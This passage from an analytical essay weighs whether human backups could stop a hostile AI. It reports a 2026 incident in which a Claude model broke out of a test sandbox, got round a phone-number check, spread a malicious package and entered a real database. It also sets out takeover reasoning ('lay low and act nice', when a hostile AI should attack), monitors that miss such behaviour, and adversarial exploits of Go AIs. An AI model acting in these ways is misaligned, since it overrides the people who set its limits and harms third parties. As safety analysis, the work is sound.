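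Whether their hypothesis holds depends on how firm the limits are. In *From AGI to ASI*, Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) accept that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, even if AI progress continues far beyond human level, and that nobody can be certain it could rearrange matter at will with tiny robots. But a superintelligence could fall well short of omnipotence and still be far more capable than humans.

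### Limits on prediction

A plan with many steps depends on predicting how the world will react to each of them. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits such predictions for any intelligence, however great. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is e, and it grows at a rate r until it reaches a size E that makes the forecast worthless, the forecast lasts for a time

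T = (1/r) ln(E/e).

The length of a forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so even much better measurements extend it only a little. If the error doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about 20 days, and a million times more precisely by about 40. Weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when historical averages for the place are more accurate. Quantum mechanics makes perfect measurement impossible, so some error will always remain.

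Heninger and Johnson think that chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable too. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but it is an open question whether the brain as a whole magnifies tiny uncertainties into different decisions. If it does, an AI would find it harder to control a person precisely over the long term, because it couldn't always foresee how that person would respond to what it said.

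Chaos does limit prediction, but an AI can often work around that limit. It may be able to predict a chaotic system's statistics even when it can't predict the system's exact path. An AI that couldn't tell which of a thousand engineers would accept a bribe might still predict that about ten of them would. It could also watch what happened and adjust, as a sailor responds to gusts without forecasting each one. The mathematician John von Neumann hoped to predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones, according to a remark that the writer Gwern quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

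Chaos therefore most disrupts plans that an AI has to settle in advance and can't correct later. A plan to strike everyone on Earth at once is partly like this, because the AI gets no second attempt if it misjudges something. An AI that gathered power slowly could correct its mistakes, but people would have more time to notice them.

### Experiments that simulation can't replace

An AI that knew every law of physics would still have trouble working out what those laws imply. The equation that governs the electrons in a material is well known, but solving it exactly is hopeless for all but the smallest systems. Writing down the state of N electrons on a grid with K points in each direction takes about K^(3N) numbers. For the 28 electrons in one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the ingredients of salt, a coarse grid of ten points in each direction would require 10^84 numbers, more than there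 are atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists instead use approximations, which are faster but less accurate. One common method often gets a basic electrical property of crystals, the band gap, wrong by a factor of two or more. A much better method is still off by around 10% for some simple materials, and its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons. If a calculation takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons, it takes about two years for 1,000 and 19,000 years for 10,000. A superintelligence would presumably find better approximations, but nobody knows how much better they can get. Until it found them, it would have to make the material and measure it.

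*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) calls this an "experimental bottleneck". Research alternates between forming hypotheses and testing them. Most hypotheses fail, and each test takes as long as the physical processes involved. More laboratories allow more tests at once, but they help less when the result of one test determines what to try next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also lists the need for experiments among the limits that would apply even to an optimal reasoner.

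Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to run tests together, which could save it months. Suppose it needs twenty yes-or-no answers to choose among a million hypotheses, and each answer takes a two-week cell culture. Asking one question at a time would take 40 weeks. If the AI had written out all million hypotheses in advance, it could number them in binary and run one test for each of the twenty digits at the same time, which would take two weeks.

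The shortcut works only if the right answer is on the list and the AI can devise a test for each digit. When an experiment produces a result that none of the hypotheses allowed for, the AI needs a new list and another fortnight. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect expect a superintelligence's lists to be nearly complete, while people who believe in the bottleneck expect surprises. Neither side has evidence from an actual superintelligence. Experience with the band gap suggests that surprises remain common even where people know the underlying laws perfectly.

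Some sceptics go further and argue that an AI's plan fails if even one step cannot be calculated. The post *10 quick takes about AGI* calls this kind of claim misleading, because an AI may be able to avoid the calculation. In the discussion of the post, its author accepts that advanced nanotechnology might require trial and error even for a superintelligence, but thinks the trials could be quick or cheap. Machine learning already reduces the number of experiments researchers need in drug development and materials science. Another participant replies that the popular claim is about an AI that succeeds on its first attempt.

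That reply matters for backups because an AI that needs even a few rounds of experiments must have a laboratory, supplies and, until it has capable robots, people to do the bench work. Arranging all this takes time and leaves traces, so people have longer to act. Whether they have weeks or years depends on how many rounds there are and how long each one takes. People can lengthen each round a little, for instance by making laboratories check what they are being asked to make, but they have little influence over the number of rounds.

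### Limits on computation

For some problems, every known method that always finds the exact answer becomes impractically slow as the problem gets larger. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. If planning a takeover involves problems like this, the argument goes, a superintelligence would do only slightly better than people, because even a vast increase in computing power would let it solve only slightly larger problems.

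Gwern rejects nearly every step of this argument. The proofs of difficulty concern methods that solve every case exactly, which an AI rarely needs to do. Researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1.9 million places around the world that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. An AI could also use faster hardware, exploit some peculiarity of the case, or change the problem, as companies do when they put markers on warehouse floors to guide robots that see less well than people. These objections are convincing for logistics and strategy, where a nearly optimal answer is usually good enough.

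Encryption is different because the defender chooses the problem and the attacker usually needs the exact key, whereas a planner can still use a route that is 0.05% too long. Computational hardness might therefore protect the engineers' radio messages even if it did nothing to stop the AI from planning. Gwern replies that the difficulty of the underlying problem is often among the least important factors in a system's security. The documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the US National Security Agency usually got at secrets by bypassing the mathematics, through faulty software, compromised equipment and legal orders.

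Most of these problems have never been proved hard. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a long list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once, grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, and a computer has checked the proof. Anthropic's Claude also found a refutation. Genewein and colleagues include the refutations among the feats that almost anyone might be able to repeat for a few dollars if the cost of computing keeps falling.

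Researchers had shown that many problems must be hard if the hypothesis, or a stronger version of it, was true. The refutation removes that reason to think they are hard. They may still be, but anyone whose safeguard relies on their hardness now needs another reason to trust it. The refutation is also a reason not to treat a widely believed conjecture as a law of nature, particularly when the adversary is an AI that is good at mathematics.

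A method can take less than exponential time and still be far too slow to use. For example, if the number of steps grew as 2^√n, a problem with 10,000 variables would take about 10^30 steps, and a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years. Methods of this kind for factoring large numbers have existed for decades, and people responded by using longer encryption keys. It is also still unknown whether P equals NP, meaning whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. A fast practical method that showed P = NP would break almost all the encryption in everyday use.

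A one-time pad would be secure even against an AI with unlimited computing power, because it doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve. Suppose a control room sends an encrypted four-letter order to a substation. One possible key decrypts the letters to HOLD, and another, equally likely, decrypts them to OPEN. An AI that tried every key would get every possible four-letter string, with no way to tell which was the real order.

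The pad's key has to be as long as all the messages it will ever protect, and somebody has to deliver it by hand and guard it at both ends. A plain pad also doesn't prove who sent a message, so the engineers would need separate authentication codes, some of which have a similar mathematical guarantee, to keep an AI from altering their orders or sending its own. All this seems manageable for a few dozen substations exchanging short orders. But the pad and codes protect only the messages. An AI trying to cut the power could still damage the equipment, jam the radios or persuade one of the engineers to help.

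### People as the weak link

Years ago Yudkowsky ran role-plays in which he played a confined AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting him out. He often succeeded but sometimes failed. Vermeer and Heitzenrater emphasise the failures, arguing that persuasion is an uncertain way past a safeguard and that an AI risks exposure by trying it. Two large experiments from 2026 give a better idea of how persuasive current AI is.

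The more worrying of the two is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader over 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved it another 4.6 points. Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them narrowed AI's lead to 4.1 points.

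The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, and it tied with the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 and took a minute and a half. It seems to have won by making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 when constrained. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

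AI could also get people to act. When participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Between five and ten months after the policy conversations, though, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on giving after about four and a half months.

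These results suggest an easy precaution, which is to limit a backup's guards to short, slow messages from any AI. That might reduce a current model's persuasiveness to that of a champion debater, which is still considerable, and a superintelligence might need fewer words. The fading of persuasion over time matters if an AI needs human accomplices for months, since it would have to keep persuading them, but it offers no protection against a single bad decision that takes a minute.

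Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

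The eight weeks of stealth moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a ballot on a monthly payment of $1,500, the stealth approach would have shifted support by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics, it never mentioned the policy to 40% of the stealth group. People in that group also noticed that something was off, rating the chatbot as slightly more biased and being less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues point out that their instructions were deliberately restrained and that a company could train a model specifically to persuade.

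The finding is reassuring about an AI that tries to turn the general public against a human backup through everyday chat, but much less so about a guardian whose job is to advise officials on grids, laboratories and emergency plans. Those officials would ask for its opinion, and it could then tell them that the manual controls were a waste of money. They would also have had years of good advice from it, whereas the people in the experiment had used their chatbot for a month.

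Both experiments measure average effects on ordinary participants, but an AI attacking a backup might need to persuade only one person with the right access. Suppose 1,000 people can each disable some part of the backup, and the AI has a 1% chance of persuading any one of them. The chance that at least one gives in is 1 − 0.99^1000, which is more than 99.99%. Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose rules that require several people to act together. If the same 1,000 people work in 500 fixed pairs and both members have to agree, the chance that at least one pair gives in is about 5%.

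That calculation assumes that persuading one member of a pair makes the other no easier to persuade. Colleagues share training, friends and sources of information, so an argument that works on one may well work on another. If the second member has a 50% chance of giving in once the first has, the chance that some pair fails rises back to 92%. Pairing people from different organisations, with separate sources of advice, would help keep their decisions independent.

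Refusals also help the defenders, because people who refuse may report the approach. An AI that persuades 1% of the people it approaches has to approach 100, on average, to get one to agree. Even if each person who refused had only a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that all 99 would keep quiet is less than 1%. To be useful, the reports would have to go to a person through a channel that the AI doesn't run.

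## The view that many hostile AIs would be weaker than the argument assumes

Physical limits would hold back some hostile AIs much more than others. A limited adversary is a hostile AI that is only somewhat superhuman, damaged, short of resources or opposed by other AIs. Each of these weaknesses gives some human backup a chance of being useful.

### Four kinds of limited adversary

An AI only a little better than the best human experts would make mistakes that experts could notice, and it would probably need power stations and chip factories that people run. Grid engineers are the most useful backup against it. They could cut the power to its data centres while keeping hospitals supplied, so a government could stop the AI without causing a national blackout.

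Even MIRI sees some value in preparing for weaker AIs. Its 2025 essay *The Problem* calls for an "off switch", the legal and technical arrangements for shutting down advanced AI projects everywhere. The switch is mainly meant to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, but MIRI says it would also help with "limited AI mishaps", such as bots spreading misinformation during a health emergency. Without one, MIRI expects confusion, legal disputes and delay.

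A rival AI short of computing power might be unable to do much at once, even if it were brilliant. If it had escaped with a few hundred rented processors, it could run only a few copies of itself and would first try to get more hardware. If its computing power doubled every month, it would have about a thousand times as much after ten months, so people would need to act early. The main backup in this case is a team that can visit data centres, compare the machines and electricity bills with paper records of who is renting what, and unplug anything nobody can account for. The library and the refuge would matter only if that team failed.

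A guardian might defeat a rival but lose half its data centres and have its goals corrupted in the fight. It would still know where the refuge was and how the engineers planned to restart the grid. But it might no longer be able to reach the refuge, and it wouldn't know about changes people made after it lost sight of them, such as new radio codes or a different fuel store. The offline library could then be valuable, because the fight would have wrecked much of the equipment people relied on and they could no longer trust the guardian's instructions for repairing it. If the guardian needed people to repair its own machines, the engineers would also have some bargaining power.

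An AI might also have to hide from other AIs that would stop it if they noticed it. It then couldn't jam every radio or order a warehouse full of laboratory equipment, and it would have to make its sabotage look like accidents. Engineers who inspected the sabotaged equipment themselves might recognise tampering that the computer logs recorded as a fault, and the AI couldn't edit their paper records. They could alert the guardian, which could do far more about it than they could. All this assumes that the other AIs keep opposing the hidden one and don't strike the kind of bargain that Yudkowsky expects.

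### Why a weak AI might not wait

A patient AI would try to avoid fighting under any of these conditions. It would cooperate until it had enough computers, or had repaired itself, and attack only when it was sure to win. If every hostile AI did this, people would hardly ever face a limited adversary. Even fairly unintelligent humans manage this strategy, and MIRI considers it too obvious for a superintelligence to miss: "Lay low and act nice until you have an opportunity to seize power".

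Waiting is the better choice only if the AI can expect to survive the wait. Let p be its chance of winning now, q its chance once it is strong, and r the chance that something removes it in the meantime. If it counts removal as a defeat, and the costs of fighting are the same either way, it does better to attack now when

p > (1 − r)q.

In an invented example, an AI has a 30% chance of winning if it attacks now (p) and a 99% chance if it survives for a year and then attacks (q). If its risk of removal is 5% each month, it has a 54% chance of lasting the year, so it should wait, which gives it about a 53% chance of winning. If the monthly risk is 10%, its chance of lasting the year drops to 28%, and it does slightly better by attacking at once, even though it will probably lose.

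One source of that risk is the developer, who may retrain the AI to change its goal or replace it with a newer model. An AI due for replacement in three months can't wait a year to act. It might not mind being replaced, though, if it expected its successor to share its goal.

Competition also puts pressure on an AI to act early. MIRI points out that people could threaten a superintelligence by building a second one with different goals, and another company or country might do that without intending any threat. Sotala observes that an AI that expects a competitor to move first may attack even when its odds are poor. The faster AI improves, the stronger this pressure becomes, because an AI that hides for a year may then face much more capable rivals.

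An AI could also attack too soon because it overestimated its strength or didn't know about a secret backup. MIRI accepts that the first AIs to plot against their evaluators will be fairly bad at it. It cites the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, in which a model with secret instructions tried, incompetently, to work out when lying would get it released. Such mistakes are easiest to imagine in an AI only somewhat above human level, and become harder to count on as the AI gets cleverer.

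These replies are much stronger when the hostile AI is a rival or a closely supervised model than when it is a trusted guardian. Nobody is hunting the guardian or planning to switch it off, so its r may be close to zero and it can wait for decades. Supervision raises r, which gives a hostile AI a reason to attack earlier. This could mean more attacks but weaker attackers, which may be a good trade for someone designing a backup.

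### What AIs did in 2026

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The model's task in each test was to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

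The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public store from which most Python software comes. Registering there required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. To buy a number, it tried credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The phone-number check only made Mythos 5 find another route, though it is the sort of ordinary obstacle that people might hope would stop a rival AI with no money.

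Anthropic blames what it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite clear evidence that they were real. When researchers re-ran parts of the episode with stronger hints of this, it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. A second, internal model stopped once it realised that it was attacking a real system. That may have been luck, since it usually continued when researchers re-ran it from earlier points.

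Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the exercise. Mythos 5 still pursued its task in a way that harmed other people, which makes it hostile, if only mildly, in the sense used here. The incidents somewhat support the idea that a capable AI can act rashly because it has misread its situation. They can't show whether an AI with a secret plan would be equally rash, because these models had no such plan, and an AI that was successfully waiting to act would not appear in a record like this.

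The incidents also provide a real detection time to replace the invented one in the earlier discussion of the vulnerability window. One happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so detection took months longer than the attack. Anthropic has since added live monitors that it says catch such behaviour reliably. But another kind of monitor it tested, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A backup that relies on AI for its warnings could fail in the same way.

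Criminals and governments also used AI to attack computers in 2026. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November that such attacks had risen markedly since September. It judged that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers' tools were fast, cheap and persistent, but they exploited familiar weaknesses and were easy to detect. The NCSC warned that later tools might be stealthier.

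A week later the agency was more worried. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test it had built, which had no planted flaw for them to find. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The November finding still describes the attacks up to then, but may not apply to attacks that use the newer models.

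Very little of this applies to a superintelligence. In the attacks that the NCSC studied, people chose the targets, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker would have lacked. Good practice closes known weaknesses, but a superintelligence would presumably find unknown ones. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low. The year's events do show that AIs far short of superintelligence can do unauthorised harm, and that ordinary precautions would prevent much of the harm people have so far done with them.

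### How long AIs might stay near human level

People would be more likely to meet a somewhat superhuman AI if such AIs existed for years before anything much stronger. MIRI wrote in *The Problem* that once AI can do a task at all, it soon "vastly outstrips" any human at it. One commenter replied that this was false of chess, Go, mathematics, essay writing and programming. A defender of the essay conceded that the wording was hyperbolic, and said that chess programs took about forty years to go from playing at a level comparable with people to being far better than anyone, while Go programs took about eight years from their first respectable play.

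The defender still thought the general point was right, because people usually can't compete with AI for more than a few years after it reaches professional standard. The critics thought those few years mattered a great deal. If AIs about as good as people at software engineering and AI research were around for several years, everyone would have a warning. Researchers could study how such AIs go wrong and use them to guard against stronger ones. One participant judged that three such years would make an AI takeover about three times less likely.

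Another participant compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. The participant argued that what people learn from the harmless baby dragon has to work on the first try with an adult that can burn the city down, whether it grows up in a day or a decade. A critic answered that experience often does carry over, as when a machine built in America works in Australia, so anyone making the argument has to identify what changes between the two stages.

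The dragon analogy is a good argument against trusting a backup to stop a superintelligence just because it stopped something weaker. It counts less against a backup meant for weaker AIs. Engineers could rehearse a grid restart against today's best hacking models, learn what goes wrong and fix it, and the exercise would resemble a real attack by such an AI fairly closely. Success would not show that the restart would work against a superintelligence.

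The length of this stage depends on how fast AI is improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports that judgement.

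If getting from roughly human-level AI to an overwhelming one would have taken three years at the old pace, it would take about 26 months at 1.4 times that pace, about 19 months at 1.9 times, and just over a year at 2.9 times. It would also take about a year if the pace is already double the old one and doubles again every year. The three-year figure is a guess, and at any constant pace the time needed is proportional to it.

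Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the compounding case seriously. AI progress comes partly from better software and partly from more computing. If computing grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing to test their ideas, so their labour has to speed up even more. In Cotra's simple model, the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in software, or a factor of roughly 4 to 9. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the factor today to about 10. If the acceleration keeps feeding on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

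Others are less sure that it will. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but considers a runaway acceleration after that "far from inevitable". A doubling of progress without much more computing power shows that a shortage of it hasn't stopped the process so far, though one still could later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more alarmed, and points out that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, including the analysis behind that finding.

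These figures make it unwise to count on several years in which the best AIs are only slightly superhuman. A backup designed for that period might take five years to build and be ready only after it had ended. But weaker AIs would still be around, since people would keep running old and cheap models. A shortage of computing power, damage from a fight or the need to hide could also limit even a very advanced AI. METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, so it gives little idea of how quickly AI is getting better at acquiring factories or keeping a conspiracy going.

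### A worked example

A backup doesn't have to help in most cases to be worth having. The following numbers are purely illustrative. Say that 80% of the hostile AIs people might face are overwhelming, and that against these a backup raises the chance of survival by 1 percentage point. The other 20% are limited, and against these it adds 30 points. The average gain is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 30 = 6.8 points.

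Limited adversaries account for 6 of the 6.8 points, although they are only a fifth of the cases. Someone who accepted the capability-gap argument in full for the overwhelming AIs would replace the 1 with a 0, and the gain would still be 6 points. Other shares give these results:

| Share of hostile AIs that are limited | Gain from overwhelming cases | Gain from limited cases | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
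| 1% | 0.99 | 0.30 | 1.29 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 1.50 | 2.45 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 6.00 | 6.80 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 15.00 | 15.50 |

The limited cases supply more than half of the gain once they make up more than one case in 31, or about 3%. Anyone who dismisses backups therefore has to argue that nearly all hostile AIs would be overwhelming, not just most of them, or that the 30-point estimate is far too high. If a backup added only 3 points against a limited adversary, the total gain at the original shares would be 1.4 points.

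The backup's value depends on the share of limited adversaries among the AIs that reach it, and a working guardian would change that share. If the guardian stopped 95% of the limited rivals but only 20% of the overwhelming ones, then out of every 100 rivals, 1 limited and 64 overwhelming ones would get past it. Limited adversaries would be about 1.5% of those left, and the average gain against all of them would fall from 6.8 points to about 1.4. The waiting objection also implies a lower share, because patient limited AIs become overwhelming before anyone has to fight them.

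The guardian can't protect people from itself. If it turns hostile while damaged or only slightly superhuman, people face a limited adversary with no guardian to stop it. The case for backups therefore depends a good deal on how likely a guardian is to fail early, before it has become both powerful and trusted.

### What a backup costs

Spending on a backup is easiest to justify when the backup has other uses. Engineers who can run a grid by hand are also useful after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, and the NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on its critical infrastructure within two years. A team that inspects data centres could also catch human criminals. A refuge is useful only in a global catastrophe, so spending on one needs a stronger argument.

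False confidence in a backup could do harm that outweighs the cost of building it. A government that believed it could always go back to manual control might install a guardian AI sooner, test it less or give it more authority. Successful drills would add to the danger if officials forgot that they had practiced against a weak opponent.

A backup can also take effort away from making the guardian safe. Suppose the guardian has a 10% chance of turning hostile, and that people would survive in 10% of those cases without a backup. The risk of dying is then 0.10 × 0.90, or 9%. A backup that raises survival by 6.8 percentage points, to 16.8%, reduces that risk to 0.10 × 0.832, or about 8.3%. But if the diverted effort raised the chance of hostility from 10% to about 10.8%, it would cancel the benefit. If the backup raised survival by only 1.4 points, a rise to 10.2% would be enough.

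Backups could also give people false confidence and lead them to install a guardian too early, when it is more likely to turn on them. How much safety work a backup displaces depends on who builds it. Training grid engineers takes few people away from AI research, but designing monitors and secure data centres requires many of the specialists who would otherwise work on the guardian, so those projects are the most likely to reduce safety overall.

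## How far superior skill makes up for fewer resources

A hostile AI might start with far fewer resources than people have. An escaped rival would own no land, weapons or power stations, and even with a guardian, people would still hold most of the world's territory and armed forces. The capability-gap argument holds only if skill makes up for the whole shortage, in which case a human backup is one more resource that makes no difference. If skill makes up for only part of it, a backup could be enough to keep the AI from winning.

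Nobody can run this contest as an experiment, so the evidence has to come from other contests between skill and resources.

### Chess with missing pieces

In an odds game of chess, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Computers have long been too strong for people at ordinary chess, but a missing piece can still make the game close. Chess ratings show how close. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score, counting a draw as half a point, is

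1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In chess, a 200-point rating lead gives an expected score of 76%. A typical International Master is rated about 2400, a strong grandmaster about 2600, and the world's best players about 2800.

Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) explains how several programmers trained versions of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero to play without a knight, a rook or a queen, using practice games against a program that imitates strong human players. The training seems to have helped a great deal. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that in March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat an early version that played without a knight, with six wins, two losses and two draws. That December Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating as Navara, won only one game against the specially trained version, lost six and drew seven.

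The table shows later results. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs these versions on his home computers, reported most of the knight and queen results in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) and Nakamura's results in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025). The rest come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

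| Leela starts without | Human's time per game | Opponent | Score (Leela first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Fabiano Caruana, world number 2 | 8.5–0.5 |
| Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Hikaru Nakamura | 14–2 |
| Knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Joel Benjamin, rated 2473 | 3.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world top 50, average 2714 | 44.5–14.5 |
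| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Players in Jerusalem, average 2166 | 22–9 |
| Queen (opponent gives up a knight) | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, top grandmaster | 14–20 |
| Queen | 1 minute | Players rated over 3000 for one-minute games on the Lichess site | 363–83 |

Leela usually moves within a second or two whatever the time limit, so extra time mainly helps the human. Benjamin had an hour for each game when he won his match in January 2025. The next day Caruana, a much stronger player, had three minutes for each game and managed only one draw in nine.

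The rook results allow a rough estimate of how much a slower game helps the human. Without a rook, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in the fast games and 2321 in the slow ones. By the formula above, someone rated 2321 would be an even match for it in a slow game but would score only about 3% in a fast one. However, the slow event was small, and many of the players were young and probably underrated.

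Even with plenty of time, people had to play extremely well to win. Leela Chess Zero reports that nobody who started a rook ahead won a slow game with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another engine, and that some players lost with 90 to 92%. The best players would probably do better. Blass (2025), who later organised the Jerusalem event, wrote in October that they would still beat Leela in slow games if it started without a knight.

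Practice also helps. Xiong, the only player to win the $300 prize in the 2026 challenge, had a losing record on his first day. He said his many one-minute games against the version without a queen had helped. People would probably not get practice games against a hostile superintelligence.

Superior skill also helps less when the stronger side has fewer options. In the discussion of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, one participant who had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games of chess describes beating Leela after about nine attempts, with Leela starting without its knights and bishops. The participant traded pieces until Leela had so few possible moves that they could check each one for danger. Grid engineers could do something similar by falling back on hand-operated breakers and a short paper list of orders, which would give an AI fewer ways to interfere than a complicated automated system.

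These handicaps are smaller than they look. By the traditional count, in which a pawn is worth one point and a queen nine, each side starts with 39 points, so Leela without its queen still has 77% of its usual material. An AI running on a few hundred rented processors would have far less than 77% of humanity's resources. But unlike a chess engine, which can't recruit its opponent's pieces or buy new ones, an AI could earn money, hire people and buy hardware.

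Chess also has fixed rules, and both players can see the whole board, so Leela can't win with a move its opponent didn't know was legal. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to do something very similar. And chess players take turns, but an AI that thinks thousands of times faster than people wouldn't have to wait for them to move. A prepared defender would therefore get the benefit of a slow game only if physical limits slowed the AI down.

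### Go and the gaps in superhuman play

Chess shows how much a very skilled player can achieve with fewer pieces, but such a player can still have a weakness that a much worse player can exploit. The clearest example is from Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a free Go program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a second program trained purely to beat KataGo.

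The attacking program played many games against frozen copies of KataGo and could query KataGo's network for its response to any position. It learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capture all of it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring.

The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo was already much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% when KataGo did ten million steps of search for each move, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet the attacker was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs whom KataGo would easily beat, so the three cannot be ranked in a single order of skill.

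People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He even won at odds, giving the superhuman bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone.

KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions that featured the trick. The original attacker then won only against the weakest settings. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired program, it won 47% of games at the setting where it had once won 97%.

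Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more thorough repairs:

- KataGo's developer kept adding examples of the trick to its training. A new attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even with KataGo searching 65,536 steps per move.
- The researchers put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program, won 81% of games when the program searched 512 steps per move. At 4,096 steps it won only 4%, but the last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% at 65,536.
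- They built a new Go program on a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's design was to blame. It lost 78% of its games to an adapted version of the original attacker.

The repairs did increase the resources needed for an attack, and defending against any one attack that didn't change took few resources. Tseng and colleagues think a fully robust Go program may be possible but will probably need significant design changes.

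*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a more recent study of a card game, also finds that playing strength is a poor guide to how exploitable a program is. Programs that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against opponents trained to exploit them. Each program faced only one such opponent, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

A superintelligence might therefore have a weakness that people could exploit, despite its great average skill, and the capability-gap argument is wrong if it treats superior skill as proof that there is none. But people would have to find the weakness. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had used these tricks before a machine discovered them. The attacking program needed the equivalent of more than 2,000 days on a single high-end processor, even though KataGo couldn't change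 its play in response.

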